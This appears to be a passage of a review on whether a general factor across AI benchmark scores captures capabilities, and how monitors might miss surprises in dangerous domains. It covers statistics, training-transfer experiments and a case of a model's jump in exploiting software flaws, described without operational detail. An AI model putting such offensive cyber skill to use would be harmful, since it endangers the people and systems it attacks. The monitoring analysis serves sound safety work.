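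MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated positively, at 0.59, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.53. These pairs also had the highest correlations when Krakauer removed only the time trend. This suggests that hard reasoning tests form one group and more routine arithmetic and programming tests form another. The first group may not be stable, though. Within single periods, after removing each period's first component, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond dropped from 0.92 to 0.13.

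Zhu adjusted for date in a larger and more recent sample, the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026. Release date explains about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). After Zhu removed a linear time trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Before downloading the data, Zhu had set a 15-point drop as the threshold for a substantial date effect, and the drop was 14.9 points. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

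Other versions of the analysis gave larger drops, but they also show that this measure is unstable. Keeping one configuration per base model cut the rows from 96 to 89 and produced a drop of 24.1 points. It also raised the share before adjustment from 74.5% to 90.2%, a bigger change than the date adjustment made with all 96 rows. Replacing ordinary correlations with rank correlations raised the share to 94.5%.

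The number of factors is less sensitive to the adjustment for release date. Parallel analysis kept one factor both before and after it, so these models still vary along a common dimension that a linear time trend can't explain.

This is evidence against the third explanation as a complete account, but it doesn't distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. Zhu points out that strong correlations are consistent with both a single capability and several that improve together. This is also true among models of the same age, because developers with large budgets can work on more skills, and companies often release a large and a small version of a model on the same day. Both would make scores correlate within a release window even if every skill needed separate work. Removing the time trend also removes real progress in data and methods, so the adjusted factor is not a purer measure of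 ability than the original.

### Whether economic benchmarks measure something separate

Zhu's main question was whether benchmarks of paid or tool-using work measure anything that other tests don't. Four of the study's 12 benchmarks test such work. GDPval compares models' work on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 gives an agent tasks to do on the command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether an agent can handle simulated users' requests while following a policy. If developers had to improve models' performance on such work separately, these four benchmarks might form their own factor.

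The four tests of paid work did not form a second factor, because parallel analysis left only one factor after the date adjustment. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four tests had their highest loadings on the same one, between 0.50 and 1.01. But a hard coding test and a test of factual knowledge also loaded strongly on that factor, at 0.82 and 0.69, so it isn't specific to paid work. The three factors were also strongly correlated, and some loadings were very uncertain, such as the one for τ²-Bench, whose interval runs from 0.10 to 0.78.

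The prediction test described earlier gave a different result. Release date and model size alone explained 46% of the variance in scores on a hidden economic benchmark, while the average score on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% and three factors explained 81%.

Using three factors gave a small but fairly consistent improvement, lowering the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark has variance 1. Predictions improved for three of the four benchmarks individually, while the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. The reduction in error was nearly the same with 89 distinct base models, and it grew to 0.059 when Zhu used five factors.

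These results come from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. Another linear method, the elastic net, gave almost the same gain. But with the two decision-tree methods, using three factors increased the squared error, by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods predicted worse overall and can easily fit noise in a sample of 96, so the linear results deserve more weight. However, Zhu's plan did not specify a method, so ridge regression was chosen after the data were available.

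The extra factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so what a single index misses isn't specific to economic work. The test also doesn't show that academic benchmarks alone can predict economic work, because three economic benchmarks were always among the eleven predictors. Zhu suggests hiding all four economic benchmarks together as a sharper test, but the study did not run it.

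The three factors explained 88% of the variance in GDPval scores, but some predictions were still far off. Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models that fell furthest below theirs. Zhu suggests that GDPval tests agent skills that the other benchmarks measure only indirectly.

### Giving every model the same preparation

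A model may do well on a benchmark because it is generally capable or because its developer trained it on similar questions. Analysts usually cannot adjust for such training, because most training data is secret. Experiments can get around this by changing the training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, which should reduce the advantage of models that had already trained on similar questions.

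The experiment covered 61 open models from six families and 24 benchmarks in areas including language understanding, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, using that benchmark's training questions. They tested each copy on questions outside its training set.

The rankings became much more alike after the training. The average Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. It increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before the training and 88% after it. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, had one of the largest increases, with its average τ with the other benchmarks rising from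 0.23 to 0.74.

The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, while the second's fell from 13% to 7%. Among the 26 Alibaba Qwen models, the first component's share rose from 74% to 93%. Differences in how models were prepared therefore seem to produce a good part of the smaller components in ordinary score tables. This fits well with Epoch AI's interpretation of "Claudiness" as a result of Anthropic's training priorities.

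The general factor that remains after equal practice is harder to reconcile with a strict contingent world. If abilities were unrelated, equal practice would not make a mathematics benchmark and a common-sense benchmark rank the models in much the same order. Zhang and colleagues found that, after practice, models' scores on the first component rise with the computation used for pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They call what this component measures "model potential".

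The extra training does not seem to have created this potential. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the models, before the extra training, predicted text written in 2025, after all of them had been released. For base models, the ranking on this measure agreed with the benchmark rankings after the extra training at an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models the agreement was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

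The choice of models and tests probably favoured a strong first component. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes model rankings more similar across benchmarks. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions, with no long agent tasks. The team also dropped six benchmarks whose scores followed odd patterns during training, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. Rankings on those six might have agreed less with the rest.

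The method also needs access to the model and a suitable set of practice questions. In *Test-Time RL Alignment Exposes Task Familiarity Artifacts in LLM Benchmarks*, Heckel notes that such questions are often hard to find and that the results depend on which ones are chosen. Heckel proposes a version that uses reinforcement learning at test time and needs only one sample for its first stage.

A monitor can use a model's score after practice to see what someone could get from the model with a modest amount of training, whereas the ordinary score shows what it can do today. General capability seems to predict the score after practice better than it predicts the ordinary score.

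### Training in one domain and testing in another

Training a model on logic puzzles should help it with science about as much as training on science does in the deep world, and not at all in the contingent world. Researchers have tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of answers that earn rewards more likely. In mathematics, for example, the reward can come from a program that checks the final answer.

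Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, each on about 5,000 problems from a single domain. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The puzzle domain mixed 36 other types of task. They tested every copy in all four domains. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed during training.

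| Test | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science | Trained on logic | Trained on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 25.7 | 20.8 | 24.2 | 18.2 |
| Science (GPQA) | 9.0 | 27.3 | 13.4 | 18.5 |
| Logic | 9.0 | 3.6 | 76.6 | 12.8 |
| Puzzles | 3.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 26.7 |

The results for mathematics are close to what the deep explanation predicts. On the mathematics test, the models trained on the other three domains gained on average 82% as much as the model trained on mathematics. The equivalent figure is 50% for science but only 11% for logic and 12% for puzzles, which is closer to what the contingent explanation predicts. The model trained on logic finished with a score of 98% on the logic test, while the other three finished between 26% and 33%.

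Some of these gains may not reflect better reasoning. All four copies started at 8% to 11% on GPQA, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer before training. Training on mathematics raised its score to 20% and training on logic raised it to 22%, both still below the guessing rate. Learning to choose one of the four options would be enough to explain these gains, without any improvement in science.

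Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took more care to rule out such effects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 problems from each of six domains and continued each run until accuracy stopped improving, which gave the model time to learn the answer format. They then repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model that follows instructions better.

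The pattern was similar for both models. Performance in mathematics, coding and science benefited from training in other domains. Performance on logic, questions about data tables, and predicting what a program does without running it improved little unless the model was trained in that same domain.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the pre-training data. Mathematics, code and science are common there, so a model already has many of the necessary skills, and almost any reinforcement learning will bring them out. They cite earlier experiments in which training with random or wrong answers still improved results. Logic puzzles are rarer in the data, so a model has to learn to solve them from scratch. Yang and colleagues offer the same explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, pre-training raises many skills at once, producing something like the deep world, and later training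 adds separate skills.

Transfer was also uneven in other experiments. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) divides domains into structured ones, such as mathematics and code, and unstructured ones, such as law and finance. It reports that training on structured domains improved performance in other structured domains but not in unstructured ones. Training on unstructured domains helped with structured ones but did little for other unstructured ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Training on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on those subjects with an automatic checker. Open-ended conversation improved most when training used open-ended prompts and a model to score the answers, while training with an automatic checker soon stopped improving it.

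*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training a model on games raised its algebra results by 21.8%, even though the model did poorly on the games themselves. It had little game skill to transfer, so the training more likely brought out algebra it could already do or taught it to present answers properly. Rewards in these experiments jumped early as models learned the required format.

The training method also affects whether gains in mathematics extend to other domains. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open models that were strong at mathematics, and also trained models on mathematics alone. Models tuned with reinforcement learning improved in other domains too, while models trained to imitate worked solutions generally did not. Two models with the same mathematics score can therefore differ a great deal in other domains, depending on how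 they were trained.

Training in one domain can lower scores in another. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, and its science score fell from 38% to 25%. When they reversed the order, the science score reached 41%. Training on science before logic left the logic score 8 points lower than training on logic alone, but mixing the two domains avoided the loss. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often hurt coding. It also found that training a base model on code could make its other answers harder for the grading software to read, so some drops in score don't reflect a loss of ability.

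All of these experiments used fairly small open models and short training runs, while leading developers train on many domains together. Their results still affect how far a monitor should trust a general factor. The mathematics, coding and science tests that make up most benchmark tables cover subjects that improve with almost any training. A table with more tests of less common subjects might well have a weaker general factor. Scores on such subjects can also rise quickly. In the logic experiment, training on about 5,000 problems raised the logic score by 77 points and the score on other puzzles by 3.

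### Japanese training data and a second component

Differences in pre-training data can also create a large separate component. Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, tested 35 base models on 19 benchmarks in Japanese and English. Some of the models were trained mainly on English, some were trained on Japanese from the start, and others were English models trained further on 18 to 175 billion tokens (word pieces) of Japanese text.

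The first principal component explained 65.2% of the variance and had similar weights on most benchmarks in both languages. Skills such as arithmetic and programming carried over between languages almost completely. Scores on English tests and their Japanese translations correlated at 0.98 for programming and 0.94 for school mathematics. A developer could therefore improve these skills in Japanese by training on English text.

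Knowledge about Japan did not carry over in the same way. The second component explained 15.4% of the variance and depended mainly on two sets of questions based on Japanese Wikipedia and a test of translation from English into Japanese. One of the question sets correlated negatively with most of the English tests. Accuracy on it differed by about 40 points between the models with the lowest and highest scores on the component.

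Saito and colleagues then compared the components with each model's training budget in each language, defined as its parameter count multiplied by its training tokens in that language. The first component correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of the English budget. The second correlated at 0.78 with the Japanese budget and at only 0.16 with the English one.

The contrast between 0.78 and 0.16 is partly built into the method. Principal components are uncorrelated with each other, so when the first follows the English budget this closely, the second can correlate with that budget at no more than about 0.40. The more important result is that the second component follows the Japanese budget, which the method does not force it to do. The same components appeared when Saito and colleagues kept only the 20 models whose developers had trained them from scratch. The further-trained models give more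 direct evidence, because the sample also includes the English models they started from. Among smaller models, those with extra Japanese training did better than English ones on most of the Japanese tests, but not on mathematics or programming.

The second component was visible only because the table had several tests that depend on knowledge of Japan or its language. It explains 15.4% of the variance, equivalent to about 2.9 of the 19 benchmarks, which is close to the three tests that define it. Parallel analysis might well have dropped the component if the table had included only one such test. English tests alone would not have distinguished a model that had learned a great deal about Japan from one that had not.

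## Why a high share of explained variance does not rule out local surprises

The share of variance that a general factor explains is an average over every model and benchmark in a score matrix. People monitoring AI capabilities often care about a single cell, because they want to know whether one model is much better at one dangerous task than its other scores suggest. The four calculations below show how much room a high share of explained variance leaves for such surprises. They use illustrative round numbers, not estimates for real models.

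### One large miss among 2,000 scores

Suppose a table has 100 models and 20 standardised benchmarks. Each benchmark has a variance of 1, so its squared scores add up to about 100, and those for the whole table add up to about 2,000. If one model scores three standard deviations above its predicted score on one benchmark, the squared residual is 9, or about 0.45% of the total.

If scores on that benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, the model might have scored 75% when the general factor predicted 30%. Yet if the factor explains 80% of the variance in the table, removing this 45-point miss would raise that share to only about 80.4%.

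The unexplained 20% amounts to 400 of the 2,000 units. That total could arise if every score missed its prediction by 0.45 standard deviations, or if 44 scores missed by three standard deviations and the factor predicted the other 1,956 perfectly. Real errors are spread very unevenly, as in BenchPress, where they differed 40-fold between models. A list of the largest residuals would show a three-standard-deviation miss, but the percentage of variance explained would not.

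Variance also gives every point on a benchmark the same weight. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) points out that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative, while an autopilot is useless until it almost never fails. A rise from 0% to 5% on a dangerous task could be the most important change in a table of benchmark scores yet add almost nothing to its variance.

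### Models close to a danger line

Suppose the general factor explains 80% of the variance in standardized scores in a dangerous domain. The remaining variance is 0.20, so the standard deviation of the residuals is √0.20, or about 0.45. Suppose also that a monitor sets the danger threshold at 2, which is two standard deviations above the average score, and that a new model's general capability predicts a score of 1.5. The model crosses the threshold if it beats its prediction by 0.5, which is 1.12 residual standard deviations. If the residuals follow a bell curve, the chance of this is 13%.

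The chance depends on both the explained share and the distance to the line:

| Share explained | Residual standard deviation | Chance if predicted at 1.0 | Chance if predicted at 1.5 | Chance if predicted at 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.55 | 3% | 18% | 43% |
| 80% | 0.45 | 1% | 13% | 41% |
| 90% | 0.32 | under 0.1% | 6% | 38% |
| 95% | 0.22 | under 0.1% | 1% | 33% |

A high share of explained variance is reassuring about models far below a capability threshold, but it provides little information about models just below it, which are the ones monitors worry about.

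Zhu's leaderboard is close to the 80% example. When Zhu predicted hidden economic benchmarks from the average of the other eleven, the typical error was 0.474 standard deviations, which would raise the 13% risk in that example to 15%. Using three factors cut the error to 0.433, which would give 12%, so the extra factors would hardly change the risk near a danger line.

The assumption of a bell curve matters more when the line is further away. With a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has more extreme values, scaled to the same standard deviation, the chance of crossing the line at 2 falls from 13% to 7%, but the chance of crossing a line at 3 rises from 0.04% to 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that a loading estimated mostly from average models still holds for models near the line. It may not, because hard tests can draw on a different mix of abilities from easy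 ones.

### Comparing only the strongest models

Correlations shrink when everyone in a sample is similar, an effect called range restriction. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* (2024) gives the example of college students, who vary less in intelligence than the whole population. Intelligence therefore predicts their later success less well, even though it may matter just as much. Range restriction also affects any comparison limited to frontier models.

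In the 80% example, general capability contributes 0.80 to the variance of the domain score and the specific part contributes 0.20. Suppose general capability varies a third as much among frontier models, measured by its standard deviation, and the specific part varies as much as before. The general contribution falls to a ninth of 0.80, or 0.089, and its share becomes

0.089 / (0.089 + 0.20) = 31%

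An extra unit of general capability still raises the expected score by the same amount, but frontier models differ too little in general capability for it to determine which one is best at a given task. If general capability explains 80% of the variance in each of two domains, two models chosen at random from the full table rank in the same order in both domains about 80% of the time. Among frontier models, this falls to 60%, compared with 50% by chance.

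A standard correction can undo the effect. *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* (2026), which tested mathematically gifted young people, mentions Thorndike's formula as a remedy:

r_full = u r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the restricted sample and u is the ratio of the full standard deviation to the restricted one. In the example, r is the square root of 0.31, about 0.56, and u is 3. The formula gives a corrected correlation of 0.89, whose square is the original 80%. The corrected figure describes how general capability relates to the domain across all models, but a monitor comparing this year's leading models needs the uncorrected 31%.

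Real tables show some of this pattern. Epoch AI notes that current models do differ on METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, although both correlate highly with other benchmarks across the full range of models. The assumption that specific variance stays the same is less certain. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, tested how the structure changes with capability on the Hugging Face leaderboard of six benchmarks, using the participation ratio

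(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₆)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₆²)

where the λs are the eigenvalues. The ratio is 1 if a single component carries all the variance and 6 if all six components are equal. For all 4,576 models, it was 1.7.

Sha and Zhao then sorted the models by average score and computed the ratio for successive groups of 500. It was 2.65 for the weakest group, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose to 2.52 for the strongest. Range restriction alone would give every group a higher ratio than the full table, but the upper-middle group has a lower one. The strongest group's ratio is higher, as range restriction predicts. Sha and Zhao suggest that developers of the strongest models follow different training philosophies from one another, which would give their models more varied profiles. These are the strongest models in a collection of open ones, so they may not resemble the leading commercial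 models.

The choice of models can even reverse a correlation. Scores on MATH and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, correlated at about 0.5 across the full leaderboard but at −0.64 in a selection of 188 mostly well-known models. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes. But adjusting for size left the correlations at 0.32 and −0.63, so other differences between the two samples must matter too. They also prove that if two benchmarks correlate at r, no average of them with positive weights can correlate with both at more than √((1 + r)/2). For the 188 models, this limit is 0.42, so no such average of MATH and MuSR could correlate strongly with both.

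### Many domains at once

A monitor usually watches several domains. Suppose there are 20, that a model has a 5% chance of a dangerous surprise in each, and that the surprises are independent. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

With a 1% chance of a surprise in each domain, the chance of a surprise in at least one would still be 18%. Finding the real chances requires measurements like those that exist for cybersecurity and biology.

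Independence is a strong assumption, because a developer that focuses on agent tasks may raise several related abilities at once, as the "Claudiness" component suggests. Surprises would then come in clusters, and more models would have none. In the extreme case, a model would have a 5% chance of showing all 20 surprises and would otherwise show none.

### Domains missing from the table

The calculations so far assume a known relationship between general capability and the dangerous domain. If no benchmark in the score matrix covers that domain, it has no estimated loading, so the relationship is unknown.

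In the earlier table of ten benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, the first component explains 73% of the variance. Suppose researchers add an eleventh benchmark on a new subject. If it also correlates with the others at 0.7, the share stays at 73%. If it correlates with none of them, the share falls to 66%. The original ten columns are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them could have predicted the result.

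The missing loading affects which models a monitor should worry about. With a loading of 0.89, a model two standard deviations above average in general capability has a 32% chance of crossing a danger threshold of 2, while an average model has almost no chance. With a loading of zero, both have a 2% chance, so a monitor who wrongly assumed the high loading would ignore the average model.

Almost every benchmark so far has loaded positively on the general factor, and it is reasonable to guess that the next one will too, but benchmark builders don't choose subjects at random. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that they favour tests that separate current and near-future frontier models. Human intelligence tests similarly avoid specialised knowledge, which makes people's abilities look more uniform. In the essay's example, a bat scientist would rate humans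 as excellent at vision but terrible at biosonar.

The unusual, uncontaminated benchmark that Epoch AI proposes would add a factor loading for one more subject. Zhu adds that a benchmark for an ability the existing tests don't represent needs an external criterion, an outcome measured outside the table of benchmark scores. For a test of office work, the criterion could be how well a model does real jobs. Without one, a low correlation with the other benchmarks could mean either that the new test measures a separate ability or that it measures nothing well.

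### The case that the leftover variance is mostly noise

The threshold calculation treats the unexplained 20% as real differences in ability. Much of it may come from luck, saturated tests or inconsistent testing conditions. In that case, a monitor who acts on residuals would mostly be reacting to measurement error.

A large unexplained share of variance can wrongly suggest many separate abilities. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 coding tasks, the first component explains only 16.5% of the variance in 153 models' passes and failures on individual tasks. Sha and Zhao found that only eight components were larger than those in shuffled data, although the participation ratio is 29. When they repeatedly split the models into random halves, only the first component was clearly similar in both halves, and the second was marginally similar. Single tasks are much noisier than whole benchmarks, so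 the problem should be less severe in an ordinary score matrix.

Subject scores within one exam can be similarly uninformative. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) analysed 29 models on Humanity's Last Exam, which sorts its questions into eight subject areas. They found no evidence that the subject scores measure separate abilities. Their simulation showed that 29 models would have been enough to detect clearly distinct abilities, so the result is more convincing than most null results from small samples. The result doesn't rule out small differences, and the models' rankings varied between subjects somewhat more than a single factor predicts.

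Human testing has the same difficulty, even after a century of refinement. *Structural validity of the German WISC-V beyond primary assessment* (2026) reports a reliability coefficient of 0.85 for the general factor in the German version of a widely used children's intelligence test. The coefficients for the specific factors range from 0.07 to 0.51, and only processing speed exceeds the usual minimum of 0.50.

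Saturation creates a different kind of false signal. When most models score near 100%, the few points separating them may come from luck and faulty questions, and standardising the benchmark scales these differences up to a variance of 1. Leading models already scored around 90% on HumanEval when MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, so there was little variation left in programming scores. This weakens Krakauer's suggestion that programming and hard general knowledge are nearly independent, which was based on a correlation of only 0.04 between the two benchmarks.

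Searching a table for large residuals also produces false alarms. If the residuals in the 2,000-score table were only normally distributed noise, about 45 scores would still beat their predictions by more than two residual standard deviations, and about three of those would do so by more than three standard deviations. Similarly, a model with no unusual abilities that takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

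This is a good argument against reading meaning into ordinary residuals, but it is weaker for very large ones. The jump in the first calculation was three standard deviations of the benchmark's scores, which is 6.7 residual standard deviations when the factor explains 80% of the variance. Normally distributed noise would almost never produce a jump that large, so something systematic must have caused it. The cause could be a new ability, but it could also be a leaked answer key or a software fault.

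### Repeated runs and parallel tests

A residual can be split into three parts:

residual = s + q + e

Here s is the model's real ability in the domain beyond what the general factor predicts, q is the effect of this test's quirks, such as its answer format or leaked questions, and e is random variation in one run. Rerunning the test changes only e. A parallel test, which measures the same domain with new questions and preferably a different format, changes q and e but not s.

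Suppose the general factor leaves 0.20 of the variance in a test's scores unexplained. If the residuals from two runs of the test correlate at 0.75, then 0.15 of the variance is repeatable and 0.05 is luck. If the residuals from the test and an equally good parallel test correlate at 0.50, then 0.10 of the variance, half of what the general factor missed, is domain ability. The other 0.05 of the repeatable variance comes from quirks of the test.

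A single run can't separate error from unusual abilities, and neither can detailed records about the models. When Hardy and colleagues divided the variance in leaderboard scores by benchmark, contributor, architecture and type of tuning, 15% remained unexplained. That is about a quarter of the variance that doesn't come from differences in benchmark difficulty, and it could include both error and unusual abilities.

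*Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (2019), a psychology study of self-control, found that factors explained 58% of the variance in survey measures on average but only 23% in measures from behavioural tasks. Here too, the factors may have missed something real, or the tasks may have measured people unreliably. Retesting the same people helps to distinguish these explanations, because unreliable scores change from one session to the next.

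Once the reliability of two tests is known, a simple correction removes the effect of random error from their correlation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

The benchmarks' reliability determines how much of the leftover 30% in the ten-benchmark table is measurement error. If each benchmark has a reliability of 0.70, correcting for error raises the observed correlation from 0.7 to 1.0, and the leftover is entirely error. If each has a reliability of 0.95, the correction raises the correlation only to 0.74, and most of the leftover is repeatable.

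Exam boards use similar reasoning to decide whether to report separate scores for parts of an exam. According to Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, a subscore adds value only if it predicts a parallel measure of itself better than the total score does. They estimate this with

value added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 r₁ − 0.67 r₂

where r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is its corrected correlation with the rest of the exam. A ratio above 1 means the subscore is worth reporting. On an exam for trainee doctors, one subscore had a reliability of 0.86 and a corrected correlation of 0.41, which gives 1.3. Another had 0.73 and 0.97, which gives 0.9, so the total score was the better guide even to that subject. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, likewise found that subscores must meet strict standards of reliability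 and correlation to be useful. The coefficients come from simulated human licensing exams and may not suit language models, but the parallel-test criterion applies to any test.

However, the criterion measures a subscore's average usefulness, so it can miss exceptional models, just as the share of explained variance can. A domain score can add nothing for 99 models and still reveal an extraordinary ability in the hundredth. A monitor who finds a large residual should therefore retest that model. Repeated runs with varied prompt wording can easily rule out luck, but leaked answers would produce the same high score every time, so the parallel test needs questions written after the model was trained.

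Measurement problems can also hide a real surprise. If a test is so easy that every model scores near 100%, or so hard that every model scores near zero, a model with an exceptional ability may have no visible residual. Repeating the test would give the same uninformative score, so the monitor would need a parallel test of a different difficulty.

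## Dangerous capabilities and safety behaviour compared with general capability

Cybersecurity is the dangerous domain with the most public test results. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which did much better in this domain than earlier progress had suggested. Because of the model's skill at attacking software, Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. Whether the general factor would capture this jump depends on how good the model was at everything else.

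### Mythos Preview and the cybersecurity trend

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, called the model a step up over earlier ones. AppSec Adventures (2026), a blog that reposted the results, reports that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

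A model's score can be above the trend for its release date and still leave no residual if the model is equally far ahead in general capability. A monitor therefore needs to know how far the model was ahead of both the cybersecurity trend and the general capability trend.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

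For general capability, Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A comment on the online article *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the relevant figures from a later Anthropic report. The trend through eight earlier Anthropic models rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. Its general lead was therefore

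5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years

or about 5 months. The difference between 5 and 7 months is small compared with the uncertainty in the cybersecurity estimate alone. On these figures, most of the cybersecurity jump was part of a general jump, and a monitor who knew the model's general capability would have expected much of it.

The comparison is rough because the two indices use different benchmarks and trend lines. Anthropic warns that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower Mythos Preview's general score, and that few of the tests were hard enough to measure the model precisely. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks include cybersecurity tests, the general index already includes part of the cybersecurity jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* also mentions an attempt to convert the general score to Epoch AI's public scale, which gave a less impressive result, but cautions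 that the conversion may contain errors. A smaller general lead would make the cybersecurity lead more unusual.

Individual tests show a similar pattern. The table compares Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview and gives each improvement in log-odds, the scale on which the ECI adds capability and difficulty together.

| Test | Subject | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | general command-line work | 65.4% | 82.0% | 0.88 |
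| CyberGym | cybersecurity | 67% | 83% | 0.88 |
| The Last Ones, average steps | cybersecurity | 50% | 69% | 0.79 |
| Long virology task 1 | biology | 79% | 81% | 0.13 |
| Long virology task 2 | biology | 91% | 94% | 0.44 |
| Virology questions with images | biology | 48.3% | 57.4% | 0.37 |

CyberGym stood out on the second factor in the BenchPress table, but the gain on it is no larger than the gain on ordinary command-line work. The CyberGym gain would fall to 0.54 with the later score of 74% that Epoch AI uses for Opus 4.6. However, the same rise in capability can produce different gains in log-odds on different benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in slope.

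### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The jump was much larger in one part of cybersecurity, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic tested this on flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded in only two of several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, so the test's 250 attempts are much less informative than 250 independent ones. But it still beat the earlier models after Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test.

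Epoch AI also finds that much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from exploitation benchmarks and simulated attacks. The evidence that it is better at finding new flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, mostly ones with early access to Mythos Preview or similar models, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of them with the same budget. In curl, which has been heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

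A single cybersecurity score can therefore hide a large change within the domain. This matters for monitoring because finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate steps in an attack, and exploitation might have been the main step holding models back.

Measured by task length, models were also improving at cybersecurity as a whole at about the same pace as at ordinary software work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

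Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend, but the tests were too easy to show by how much. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a fairly low limit on how much text it could process.

The same problem made Mythos Preview look no better than GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks where both were near the maximum score. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI places close to GPT-5.5. AISI later tested a newer version that completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three, and a second simulated network in three of ten. With so few attempts, changes of this size could be due to chance, but the newer version also scores much higher on Epoch AI's index. A score matrix with one row per model name can therefore mix results from versions with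 quite different abilities.

### General progress or targeted training

According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic attributes the jump in general capability to advances by human researchers. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thinks Mythos Preview's larger size explains the jump. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, was almost exactly on the earlier trend in general capability.

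Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects instead that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. Cyberattacks suit reinforcement learning well because a program can check whether an attack worked. The guess is plausible, but Beren has no inside information about the training.

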